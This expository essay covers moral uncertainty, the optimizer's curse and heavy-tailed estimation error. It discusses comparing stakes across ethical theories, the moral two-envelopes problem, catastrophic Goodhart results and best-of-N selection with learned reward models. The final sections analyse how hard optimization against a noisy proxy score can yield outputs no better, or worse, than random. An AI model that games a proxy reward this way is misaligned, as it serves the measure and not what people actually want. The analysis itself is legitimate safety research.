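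Even with factual doubt, a donor choosing between two charities needs to know which charity's effectiveness is in doubt, as well as the possible ratios of their effectiveness. Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research organization Rethink Priorities, gives an example in which an oracle reveals that a donation to the first charity is equally likely to do ten times or half as much good as a donation to the second. If the donor was already sure how much good the first does, the second does 0.1 or 2 times as much. That averages 1.05, so the second is slightly better in expectation. If the donor was instead sure about the second, the first does 10 or 0.5 times as much. That averages 5.25, so the first is much better in expectation.

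Even when we are uncertain about values, two hypotheses can still share a peg, an outcome that has the same value on both and can serve as their unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. The two theories agree about humans, for the same reasons, so a human life is a natural peg. If a world has 100 humans and 800 animals, and the second theory values each animal at half a human, the total value is 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If there are actually only 400 animals, the second total should have been 300, so 500 was an overestimate.

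A peg can also produce a gap as wide as the one between A and C. Some utilitarians count only people who already exist, and others count everyone who will ever live. MacAskill and colleagues compare the 7 billion people then alive with an expected 10 to 20 trillion future people, assuming a one-in-ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species. If a present life is the peg, the stakes are roughly 1,400 to 2,900 times as high on the second view. They don't take this as evidence against the peg. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody would have argued that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed because it dominated the calculation. But the 10 trillion figure is a forecast, and the agent could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

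Some pairs of hypotheses can be put on a common scale in more than one way. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who used to think that the welfare of her family and friends mattered more than that of strangers and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She may have kept the value she gave to strangers' welfare and lowered the value of her family and friends' welfare to match, or kept the latter and raised the former. The two theories rank all options identically, but the stakes are higher on the second. An estimate of the stakes on her new view therefore has a true value only once she settles which change she has made.

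Pegs can also conflict. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Suppose that a life's value is its length in years under utilitarianism and the square root of its length under prioritarianism. Extending a life from 16 to 25 years is then worth 9 utilitarian units and 1 prioritarian unit, so using this extension as the peg makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. Using an extension from 64 to 73 years instead makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 17. The two pegs differ by a factor of 1.8, about the size of the typical error in A's and B's stakes, and no measurement would remove the difference.

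Finally, there may be nothing that fixes the scale of the stakes across hypotheses. In another of the book's examples, Beth is unsure whether pleasure or accomplishment matters, and she is certain that if both do, no amount of one can be compared with any amount of the other. If she assigns stakes of 10 to pleasure and 10,000 to accomplishment, the optimizer's curse doesn't apply, because the error $e_i$ is the distance between $\hat{s}_i$ and a true value $s_i$ that doesn't exist. Her choices still depend on these figures, but the figures are arbitrary. She can't correct them by moving them toward a prior, because a prior over stakes is a distribution over their possible true values, and these stakes have none.

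Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that utilitarianism and deontology are related in this way. They suggest using the mixture to combine the comparable theories into one "virtual" theory, then using another method to decide between that theory and the rest. If A and B share a unit and C doesn't, the agent can still add up A and B, but it needs another way to decide how much influence to give C.

### The moral two-envelopes problem

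Suppose an agent thinks that a chicken's welfare matters either 0.01 times as much as a human's or exactly as much, with equal probability. Measured in human units, a chicken is worth 0.505 on average. But the agent could equally well say that a human is worth either 100 chickens or 1, which averages 50.5. If the agent must choose between helping one human and helping ten chickens in the same way, helping the chickens has the higher expected value in human units, by 5.05 to 1, but helping the human has the higher expected value in chicken units, by 50.5 to 10, because using either species as the unit inflates the expected value of the other.

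The reason is that changing the unit changes the relative stakes of the two hypotheses. Start in human units and multiply every value on the "0.01" hypothesis by $k$. No preference on either hypothesis changes, but the average value of a chicken relative to that of a human becomes

$$\frac{0.01k + 1}{k + 1}$$

With $k = 1$ this is 0.505. With $k = 100$, which makes a chicken worth 1 on both hypotheses, it is 0.0198, or 1/50.5. The agent changed the stakes of one hypothesis by a factor of 100 just by choosing a different animal as the unit of value.

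The problem is named after a puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much as another, and you have picked one without looking inside. The other holds either double or half of what you have, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems that you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, argues that one version of the argument mistakenly compares the expected ratio, $E[B/A]$, with 1, when it should compare the ratio of the expectations, $E[B]/E[A]$. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, each is worth $75 on average, so switching gains nothing.

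The amount in your envelope is a bad unit because it is large in exactly the cases where the other amount is small. Ackermans proves that a varying unit is safe if its average is the same in each of the cases that the calculation distinguishes. The total in both envelopes meets this condition when its average is finite, because that average is the same whether you hold the larger amount or the smaller. Each envelope is expected to contain half the total.

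The repair works for money because both envelopes contain dollars. For the human and the chickens, the agent would need to measure the expected value of each in a unit that stays the same across the hypotheses. Either facts under a settled ethical view or a peg can provide such a unit.

Tomasik argues that the problem can't be solved without such a unit. In his version, two elephants are worth half as much as a human on one utility function and twice as much on another, and each function has a 50% probability. The elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. If he multiplies the first function by 1,000, which doesn't change the preferences it represents, the human has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251.

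The choice of scale can even decide whether something is good or bad. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a mostly happy life and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. For a traditional utilitarian, Jim's happiness was ten times as large as his suffering, and for a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, the suffering was ten times as large. Someone who finds both views equally plausible can write the traditional figures as +10 for the happiness and −1 for the suffering. If the happiness has the same value on both views, the negative utilitarian figures are +10 and −100, and Jim's life was bad on average (−40.5). If the suffering has the same value instead, the negative utilitarian figures are +0.1 and −1, and his life was good on average (+4.05).

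Tomasik concludes that people should not average over different moral weights unless the uncertainty is empirical. He prefers to think of his mind as a parliament in which factions with different weights bargain over resources.

### Medians agree, means do not

The disagreement between units comes from taking ordinary averages. On a logarithmic scale, the chicken's two possible weights are −2 and 0 decades in human units, and the human's are 2 and 0 in chicken units. The midpoints are −1 and 1, which is to say a tenth and ten:

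| Summary of the same uncertainty | Chicken in human units | Human in chicken units | Product (1 if consistent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.505 | 50.5 | 25.5 |
| Median on a log scale | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Medians generally agree, because inverting a ratio reverses the order of its possible values but leaves the middle one in the middle. They can disagree when there are two equally likely values, since the median is then by convention the midpoint. Means agree only if the ratio is certain, because otherwise the average of the reciprocals is larger than the reciprocal of the average.

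The size of the disagreement depends on how uncertain the ratio is. If its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ decades, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of $10^{\sigma^2 \ln(10)/2}$. This happens in both units, so their means disagree by the square of that factor:

| Uncertainty about the ratio | Mean divided by median, in either unit | Disagreement between the two means |
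|---|---|---|
| 0.3 decades | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |
| 1 decade | 14 | 200-fold |
| 2 decades | 40,000 | 1.6 billion-fold |

The choice of unit hardly matters for hypotheses as familiar as A and B, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation if the agent is unsure of C's scale relative to A's by two orders of magnitude.

Any correction of the stakes should therefore operate on their logarithms. An agent that moves $\log \hat{s}_C - \log \hat{s}_A$ part of the way toward a prior value gets the same answer whether it measures C in units of A or A in units of C, whereas applying the same rule to the raw ratio gives an answer that depends on the choice of unit.

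The mixture requires expected stakes, however, so when there is a true scale, the right figure is the mean in a fixed unit, even if it is much larger than the median. Suppose the agent knows that A's stakes are 10, and its distribution for C's has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. With the median, C's product is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which ranks it last. With the mean, it is 0.05 × 400,000 = 20,000, which ranks it far ahead. If the agent believes this distribution and wants to maximize expected value, it should serve C, and using the median to avoid that conclusion would sacrifice expected value.

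Where there is no true scale, the median isn't neutral either, because it is a midpoint between two arbitrary scales. In the chicken example with $k = 10$, the mixture itself produces the figure of 0.1, which is logarithmically halfway between the human peg and the chicken peg.

Averaging the logarithms, which gives the geometric mean, has the same symmetry. One reader proposed this to Michael St. Jules, who has written at length about comparing welfare across species. The reader gave a 1/12 probability that a human has 389 times a chicken's capacity for welfare, the ratio of their neuron counts, and an 11/12 probability that a human has about 3 times a chicken's capacity. A chicken is then worth 0.30 of a human in human units, 0.028 in chicken units, and 0.22 by the geometric mean. St. Jules objected that the geometric mean is unprincipled, because it doesn't maximize expected value. The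 geometric mean is also zero if there is any chance, however small, that a chicken has a weight of exactly zero, as it would if it might not be conscious.

### Whether humans are the right unit

St. Jules argues that we should count in human units, because much of the uncertainty about animals is factual. People care about pain because of how it feels, not because of a theory about neurons, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make a headache any milder. We don't know how far the same thing, whatever it is, happens in a chicken. St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is water, which means there is more water in the world but doesn't change the amount in a glass of water. On this view, a human is worth 1 under both hypotheses, and the right figure for the chicken is 0.505.

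St. Jules does not claim that this settles every case. Someone may be unsure whether a certain pain matters half as much as a certain frustrated preference or twice as much. Both are human experiences, so the human unit doesn't help. If the two possibilities are equally likely, whichever experience is not used as the unit comes out 1.25 times as important, in expectation, as the one that is. In such cases St. Jules would repeat the calculation with each reference point and then use something like Tomasik's parliament to decide between the results.

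Critics replied that an alien could reason in the same way. Suppose moral worth depends only on neuron count, and a human and an alien each see a 50% chance that the other has as many neurons as they do, a 25% chance that the other has ten times as many, and a 25% chance that the other has a tenth as many. Each then values the other at about three times their own worth. In an emergency, the human would save the alien's friend and the alien would save the human's, although their situations are identical. St. Jules accepts that such disagreements can arise, because each side has felt only its own kind of pain and so has different evidence, but adds that the two can make a deal to avoid working against each other.

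The critics are right that a prior over how intense experiences can be is missing. Suppose the intensity of pain in each species is independently either 1 or 100, with equal probability. Before anyone has felt anything, pain in both species has an expected intensity of 50.5. A human who then discovers that human pain is 100 should value alien pain 0.505 times as much as human pain, and one who discovers that it is 1 should value alien pain 50.5 times as much. These are the two figures from the chicken example, but they no longer conflict, because they follow from different discoveries, and neither species has to value the other's pain above its own.

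But it is unclear how anyone could make such a discovery. Another reader described a robot that has never felt anything. If told that a stubbed toe is worth −1 unit of welfare, it would be no more surprised than if told −0.001. Feeling the pain gives a person a unit to count in, but it may not tell them whether they are at the top or the bottom of the range. St. Jules's peg is therefore reasonable when the only question is how much an animal has of something we already value. It is weaker for comparing theories that might also differ about how much a human feels.

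Shiller argues that none of this undermines Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which estimated the welfare capacities of farmed species from indirect evidence such as brain size and behaviour. First, the project assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, so its uncertainty was about how the evidence relates to feelings, not about what is valuable. Second, it gave humans a value of 1 and non-existence a value of 0 in every model. Two shared points are enough to fix a scale, just as two known temperatures are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

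Shiller acknowledges that both reasons are conditional. Between them, they assume hedonism, which many philosophers think is false, and that there is a fact about how much a shrimp can suffer. If the answer depends on how we choose to classify the shrimp's states, then the apparent measurement is partly a choice of values, and Tomasik's objection applies again.

A reader also asked what happens if hedonism is only 50% likely, supposing that spending on animal welfare achieves 500 units and spending on global health 1 unit if hedonism is true, and 1 and 1,000 units if it is false. Global health then has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 250.5. Shiller replied that a critic of hedonism probably still cares about pain, for much the same reasons as a hedonist, but cares about other things as well. With pain as the peg, animal welfare should score 500 in both cases, and the two options are almost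 tied at 500 and 500.5. Global health's twofold advantage came from how the reader had scaled the second view, and the peg removes it.

### An absolute scale

Gustafsson shows that avoiding comparisons between moral theories by following only the most probable one can lead to a series of choices that is worse, on every theory the person finds at all plausible, than the opposite choices would have been. The same is true of several other rules that avoid such comparisons, including some that first put all the theories on a standard scale.

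MacAskill and colleagues think that a true scale exists even for theories that have no peg. They draw on a debate about physical quantities such as mass. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are facts about relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Others hold that each object has a mass of its own, so doubling every mass would make a different world even though every ratio stayed the same. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of value. On their account, each option has some absolute amount of choiceworthiness, so two theories can agree on every preference and still differ in scale. This explains how Sophie's two possible new views can be different theories.

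On this account, "utilitarianism" names a family of theories with the same preferences but different stakes, and the agent should spread its probability over them. Some members of such a family are easy to dismiss, such as MacAskill and colleagues' example of a prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. Tomasik agrees that an objective morality would supply a right answer of this sort, but he doesn't believe one exists.

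If the account is right, C's stakes have a true value, and the agent can overestimate them whatever C is about. But the account doesn't provide a way to measure them. The agent has only intuitions about how much could plausibly be at stake, and nothing like the balance physicists use to weigh an object. These intuitions may rule out an error of a factor of a million, but they help much less with a factor of ten or a hundred. If value is absolute, the agent would therefore be estimating a true value with a very large error, and the optimizer's curse does most harm to estimates of this kind.

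## What changes when errors or true stakes are heavy-tailed

An extreme stakes estimate can be strong evidence of extreme stakes or almost no evidence, depending on whether true values or errors produce extremes more readily. This difference doesn't appear when both are normally distributed, because the agent should then keep the same share of every estimate, however large. In the earlier example, a measured value of 4 implied an expected goal of 2, so a measured value of 100 would imply 50.

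A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail, $\bar F(x) = \Pr(X > x)$, falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{\lambda x}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every $\lambda > 0$. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. It has a single central hump like the normal, but its tail falls only as fast as $1/x$. Suppose an estimate is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both centred on 0 with a scale of 1. The expected true value is then:

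| Estimate | Both normal | Normal truth, Cauchy error | Cauchy truth, normal error | Both Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 4.56 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 9.80 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 99.98 | 50 |

When only the error is heavy-tailed, the expected true value peaks at about 0.75, for an estimate near 2.5, and then falls toward zero as the estimate grows. The expected true value is therefore lower for an estimate of 100 than for an estimate of 2.

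### When errors have the heavier tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They write the goal as $V$ and an independent error as $X$, and they model optimization as a random draw from the options for which $X + V$ is at least $t$. A larger $t$ means harder selection. If $V$ has a finite mean, $X$ is subexponential, and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than the tail of $X$, then

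$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

In the limit, the chosen option is on average no better than one picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the option is also no worse than a random one.

Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. A distribution is subexponential if, as a threshold rises, the chance that the sum of two independent draws exceeds it approaches twice the chance that a single draw does. The factor is two because a huge sum almost always comes from one huge draw, and either draw can be the huge one. Lognormal distributions (those of variables whose logarithm is normally distributed) are subexponential, and so are distributions whose tails decay like a power law.

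The shape of the tails affects how two variables are most likely to reach a large sum, such as 10. If both are standard normal, the density of 5 plus 5 is proportional to $e^{-25}$ and that of 10 plus 0 to $e^{-50}$, so an even split is most likely. If the densities instead fall as $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, 5 plus 5 gives $e^{-4.5}$ and 10 plus 0 gives $e^{-3.2}$. One variable is then more likely to contribute nearly all of the sum, and it is usually the one with the heavier tail.

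The proof splits the possible values of $V$ into four regions. It uses a boundary $h(t)$ that grows with $t$, but slowly.

| Value of V | What happens to it under selection |
|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | V is unusually low and X has to exceed t + h(t) to compensate. Both are rare, so these cases add almost nothing. |
| Between −h(t) and h(t) | X has to exceed something close to t. Its tail is so flat there that every V in this range is almost equally likely to pass, so the distribution of V keeps its shape. |
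| Between h(t) and t − h(t) | V and X are both fairly large. One very large X is much more likely. |
| Above t − h(t) | V reaches the threshold almost unaided. Its tail is too light for this to happen often enough to matter. |

Nearly all the selected options come from the second region. If the tail of $X$ falls as $1/x^2$ and $t$ is 1,000, an option with $V = 4$ is only 1.6% more likely to pass than one with $V = -4$. The fourth region determines how much lighter the tail of $V$ has to be than the tail of $X$. An option that passes because its $V$ is large has a $V$ of about $t$, so even a few such options could raise the average. The theorem therefore requires $t^p \, \bar F_V(t) / \bar F_X(t)$ to go to zero for some $p$ greater than 1.

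The converse holds under weaker assumptions. If the tail of $X$ is light enough that $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero, and $V$ has a finite mean but no upper bound, then $E[V \mid X + V \ge t]$ grows without limit, whatever the tail of $V$ looks like. To pass the threshold, an option with $V$ below some level $c$ needs an error at least one unit larger than an option with $V$ above $c + 1$ does. A standard normal error is less than a hundredth as likely to exceed 5 as to exceed 4, and the ratio for one more unit keeps falling further out. So whatever $c$ is, almost every option that passes a high enough threshold has $V$ above $c$.

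Exponential errors lie on the boundary between light and heavy tails, because each extra unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the case of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selecting for a higher measure raises the expected goal at first, but if the error averages 0.2, the expected goal levels off at about 0.81 while the measure keeps rising.

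They also estimated how selective one can safely be, given the overall correlation $\rho$ between the measure and the goal. With power-law errors, choosing a smaller fraction than roughly $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the fraction is about one in fifty billion. An agent that finds a high correlation when it checks its stakes estimates on ordinary hypotheses has therefore learned little about its most extreme estimates, unless it also knows how heavy-tailed the errors are.

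An agent may have to treat its errors as heavy-tailed even if each one is normal, because it may not know how noisy each estimate is. *How much do you believe your results* considers imaginary trials of health interventions whose true qualities are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Half the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and nobody knows which are which. A result of 3 then implies an expected quality of 0.62, a result of 5 implies only 0.53, and a result of 10 implies 1.0. The expected quality falls at 5 because a result that high almost certainly came from a noisy trial. It rises again by 10 because no trial has errors with a standard deviation above 3, so the tail of the error is still normal.

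If the noise level itself follows a lognormal distribution, the implied quality peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and does not recover. Higher results are mostly evidence that the trial was bad. A stakes estimate of 10,000 for a speculative hypothesis may likewise be evidence that the method behind it is bad.

### When true stakes have the heavier tail

Suspicion of extreme estimates can also be a mistake. Technology companies test thousands of small product changes by showing each to a random group of users, which is known as A/B testing. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed about 1,505 such experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They fitted a Student's t distribution to the true effects. This bell-shaped distribution has power-law tails that get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. The fit gave between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, which implies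 infinite variance. Most changes do almost nothing, and a few account for much of the total gain.

The errors in these experiments are close to normal because each estimate averages over millions of users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, used this to show how much of each estimate a company should believe. Their decision thresholds imply that a measured gain of 0.054% should be cut to 0.01%, or 19% of its size, while a gain of 0.081% should be cut only to 0.05%, or 62%. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the data would keep about 40% of both, cutting the smaller gain too little and the larger one too much.

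If stakes are like this, an agent that scales down all its estimates by the same proportion will miss the hypotheses that matter most. Stakes might be like this because the number of people or animals that count can vary by many orders of magnitude between hypotheses, as in the earlier comparison between utilitarians who count only present people and those who count everyone who will ever live.

But the agent can't tell from its estimates alone whether the errors or the true stakes are heavy-tailed. The two middle columns of the opening table produce the same distribution of estimates, because each adds a normal variable to a Cauchy variable. An estimate of 10 is worth 0.20 if the error is Cauchy and 9.80 if it is normal. Azevedo and colleagues faced a similar problem. Some A/B tests go wrong for technical reasons, such as a redirect that makes the new page load more slowly, and a few large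 flukes like this could make normal true effects look heavy-tailed. They limited their data to a narrow, well-understood set of experiments and warned against extending the result to other settings, such as anti-poverty programmes.

The Bing analysis works because the shape of the error distribution is known from theory and randomization makes other errors unlikely. An agent that estimates C's stakes from a chain of guesses has neither advantage. Each guess can be wrong in ways that don't average out, and one conceptual mistake can change the estimate by any factor.

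### When both tails are heavy

If the true value and the error are both Cauchy with the same scale, the expected true value is half the estimate, as it is when both are normal. But the true value is distributed differently around that average. Given an estimate of 100, it is within a few units of 50 in the normal case. In the Cauchy case, it has only about a 1% chance of being between 30 and 70. It is usually near 0, meaning the estimate is almost all error, or near 100, meaning the estimate has almost no error, and these are equally likely.

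The odds that an extreme estimate comes from a large true value rather than a large error depend on the tails of the two distributions. If one tail is heavier by more than a constant factor, it accounts for nearly all sufficiently extreme estimates. If both tails follow the same power law, the odds approach a fixed ratio. For example, suppose the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^2$ for both, and the errors are spread twice as widely as the true values. An error is then four times as likely as a true value to exceed any high threshold, so about one extreme estimate in five is real.

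An agent in this position has a lot to gain by investigating before it acts. When errors and true stakes are both normal, the agent discounts an estimate of 100 to 50, and further checking moves that figure only slightly. When both are heavy-tailed, even a crude check may distinguish a true value of 100 from one near 0.

Statisticians reached much the same conclusions decades earlier, while studying what a Bayesian should do when an observation conflicts with the prior. In 1973 Philip Dawid gave conditions under which a sufficiently extreme observation leaves the prior unchanged, and others under which it overrides the prior completely. Anthony O'Hagan developed the theory further from 1979. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the estimate is always a compromise between the prior and the observation, even when both make that value implausible. If the errors have the heavier tail,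 the agent expects wild errors and discards the extreme observation, whereas if the prior has the heavier tail, the agent expects surprising true values and discards its prior guess about where the true value lies.

Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, extended this approach to the kind of distribution in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem. They describe choosing a heavy tail as a way to resolve conflicts in favour of the source that the modeller finds more credible. The mathematics doesn't determine which source that is, so the agent has to decide whether it trusts its prior or its estimate more before it sees how far apart they are. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, add that the proofs cover fairly simple models and not yet the more complex ones used in practice.

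### Logarithms and infinite expected stakes

Errors in stakes are multiplicative, so whether they count as heavy-tailed depends on the scale the agent uses. On a log scale, the error in C's estimate is normal with a standard deviation of 2 decades. The estimate is therefore too high by a factor of more than 100 about 16% of the time, more than 10,000 about 2% of the time, and more than a million about 0.1% of the time. In ordinary units the same error is lognormal, which is already heavy-tailed.

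Extreme estimates of C's stakes can still be informative despite this result. The theorem assumes that the error is added to the true value and is independent of it. In ordinary units the error is $s(10^e - 1)$, which grows with the stakes, so the assumption fails. On the logarithmic scale the error is $e$, and the assumption can hold. If the true log stakes and the errors are both normal, the error is light-tailed and the converse applies, so higher estimates imply higher stakes without limit. The true stakes rise proportionally less than the estimates, and shrinkage can correct for this.

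Heavy tails on the logarithmic scale barely change how often C wins by mistake when all the true stakes are 10. If C's error in decades follows a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same scale of 2, the chance that C overtakes A rises only from 29% to 31%, because C needs to be just 1.08 decades too high. The chance that C's estimate is at least 10,000 rises from about 7% to 12%. But the heavier tail can make the agent's next calculation fail.

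Write $L$ for the logarithm of C's true stakes, and suppose the agent has a probability distribution for $L$ after taking everything into account. The mixture needs the expected stakes, $E[10^L]$. For any level $x$, stakes above $10^x$ alone contribute at least

$$10^x \Pr(L > x)$$

If $L$ is heavy-tailed, this quantity grows without limit as $x$ increases, by the definition of a heavy tail with $\lambda = \ln 10$. The expected stakes are therefore infinite.

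| Agent's distribution for log stakes | Same distribution in ordinary units | Expected stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Lognormal | Finite |
| Exponential tail, falling more than tenfold per decade | Power law with exponent above 1 | Finite |
| Exponential tail, falling tenfold per decade or less | Power law with exponent 1 or below | Infinite |
| Student's t | Heavier than any power law | Infinite |

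If C is the only hypothesis with infinite expected stakes, it determines every choice where it ranks one action above another, and would do so even if its probability were one in a billion instead of 5%. If two hypotheses have infinite expected stakes and favour different actions, the difference in overall expected value between the actions is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the agent cannot rank them by expected value.

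An agent can arrive at infinite expected stakes even when it carefully estimates the size of its own errors. Suppose it assumes that its errors, measured in orders of magnitude, are normal, and it learns their standard deviation from $n$ past errors. The standard Bayesian calculation gives the next error a Student's t distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. If the agent also starts out treating every order of magnitude as equally likely for C's stakes, then $L$ has the same shape and the expected stakes are infinite. A longer record makes the tail thinner, but the expected stakes remain infinite for any finite $n$.

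Setting a maximum for the stakes makes their expectation finite, but the maximum then determines how large the expectation is and, in effect, which hypothesis the agent serves. Suppose $L$ has a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2 decades, and the median of the stakes is 10. If the agent rules out stakes above $10^{10}$, the expected stakes are about 16 million. If it rules out stakes above $10^{20}$, they are about $9 \times 10^{15}$. If C has a probability of 5%, its probability times its expected stakes is 800,000 in the first case, compared with 6 for A, even though the agent thinks C's stakes are as likely to be below 10 as above it.

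A low maximum also has drawbacks, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent whose rewards are limited to a fixed range has no reason to care about gains or losses beyond it.

With a suitable prior, the agent can avoid infinite expected stakes without setting a maximum. Its posterior for $L$ is proportional to its prior for $L$ multiplied by the probability density of the error that would have produced the estimate. If either factor falls off as fast as a normal distribution, so does the product, and the expected stakes are finite. A normal prior over log stakes therefore keeps expected stakes finite even when errors follow a Student's t distribution. Normal errors of known size do the same when the prior is a Student's t, but any hypothesis whose stakes the agent has not yet estimated would still have infinite expected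 stakes.

The lower tail of the error distribution makes expected stakes infinite here, because the agent can't rule out that its estimate was far too low. The optimizer's curse, by contrast, selects for overestimates.

### When errors depend on the true value

The theorem and its converse both assume that errors are independent of true values. Under this assumption, selection is never worse on average than a random choice. For any fixed error $x$, an option passes the threshold $t$ if $V$ is at least $t - x$, and this condition can't lower the average of $V$. Raising the threshold may undo earlier gains, but the average of $V$ stays at or above its value without selection.

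Without independence, strong selection can be much worse than choosing at random, even if the estimates are unbiased for every true value. Suppose $V$ is symmetric around zero, with density $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-|v|}$. When $V$ is zero or positive, the estimate is exact. When $V$ is negative, the error is either $v^2 - v$ or its negative, with equal probability. The errors average zero for every $V$, but an option with a true value of −5 has a 50% chance of being estimated at +25. An option can therefore pass a positive threshold $t$ in two ways. It can be worth at least $t$, with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t}$, or it can be worth $-\sqrt{t}$ or less and have a positive error, with probability $\tfrac{1}{4}e^{-\sqrt{t}}$.

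| Threshold t | Average true value of the options that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | −3.9 |
| 25 | −6.0 |

A random choice averages zero. Mild selection does better, but stronger selection does worse and worse without limit, because the very bad options have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that this can happen even if the errors have the same variance for every true value, as long as the error's tail is heaviest where the true value is lowest.

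Stakes can't be negative, so the equivalent for stakes is a fall toward zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed an example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the error is usually large when the goal is small. In one version, where the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, options with a measured value above 20 have an average goal of about 1/400. Giving the error a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because a large error is then even stronger evidence that the goal is tiny.

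Dependence does less harm when the goal and the error are jointly normal. Write $a$ and $b$ for their variances and $c$ for their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that if $a$ is larger than $b$, the expected goal among options above a threshold $m$ grows as

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c} \, m$$

The covariance changes how fast the goal rises with the threshold, but the goal still rises. With a variance of 1 for the goal and 0.5 for the error, the agent gets goal value equal to 67% of the threshold if the covariance is zero, 62% if it is 0.3 and 78% if it is −0.3. The correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected options still falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

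Light tails alone don't guarantee this result. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal $V$ with an independent normal error of standard deviation 2, where harder selection raises expected $V$ without limit. If the error is removed whenever $V$ is outside the range from −1 to 1, every estimate is at least as accurate as before, but expected $V$ no longer rises without limit, because the best options no longer benefit from lucky errors and mediocre ones still do. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, since a normal error favours options at the top of the range, but their conclusion that smaller errors can make the gain bounded still holds.

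An agent could easily produce this pattern in its own stakes estimates. If it studies the most important hypotheses until it knows their stakes well, but keeps rough guesses for the others, its highest estimates will increasingly come from the rough guesses. The study helps only if the agent keeps track of which estimates are rough and gives them less weight.

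## What tests on learned reward models show

Most experiments on selection under error use reward models, which are neural networks that learn from people's preferences to score a language model's outputs. Typically, a language model writes many answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the experimenters check how good the top-scoring answer is. Because the choice is between outputs under a single learned account of value, these experiments test the statistics of selection but bear only indirectly on an agent that chooses among value hypotheses. Searches of the work on reward-model ensembles and multi-reward training found no experiment in which an agent weighs several value hypotheses by noisy estimates of their stakes, though one may exist elsewhere.

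### How far selection can go

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the true reward of that answer changes as N grows. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at quantile $u$ of the scores, so that $Q(0.99)$ is the average at the 99th percentile. The highest of N independent scores has density $N u^{N-1}$ at quantile $u$, so the expected true reward of the chosen answer is

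$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

In best-of-64 sampling, the selected answer comes from roughly the top 1% of scores half the time. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary answers well and still do badly at best-of-64 if scores stop tracking quality within that top 1%. Increasing N can make the selected answers worse on average only if $Q$ decreases over some range of scores.

Whether it does depends on the errors. Gui and colleagues first assume that the true reward is bounded and that the score adds an independent error to it. The outcome then depends on the tail of the error, much as in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem. With Gaussian (normal) errors, the top scores eventually come only from the best answers. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, selection stops helping at some point. With heavier tails, the top-scoring answers end up no better than random ones.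 If half of the answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the limits are:

| Independent error | Expected true reward as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 |
| Laplace with scale 1 | $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$ |
| Student's t | 0.5, the same as a random choice |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plateau of 0.81 under exponential errors is another case of the middle row.

With heavy-tailed errors, increasing N helps up to a point and then does harm. In the example above, that point is 11 for t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 for 5 degrees. A defect that affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until N approaches $1/\delta$, so no test with a limited number of answers can rule out a decline at larger N.

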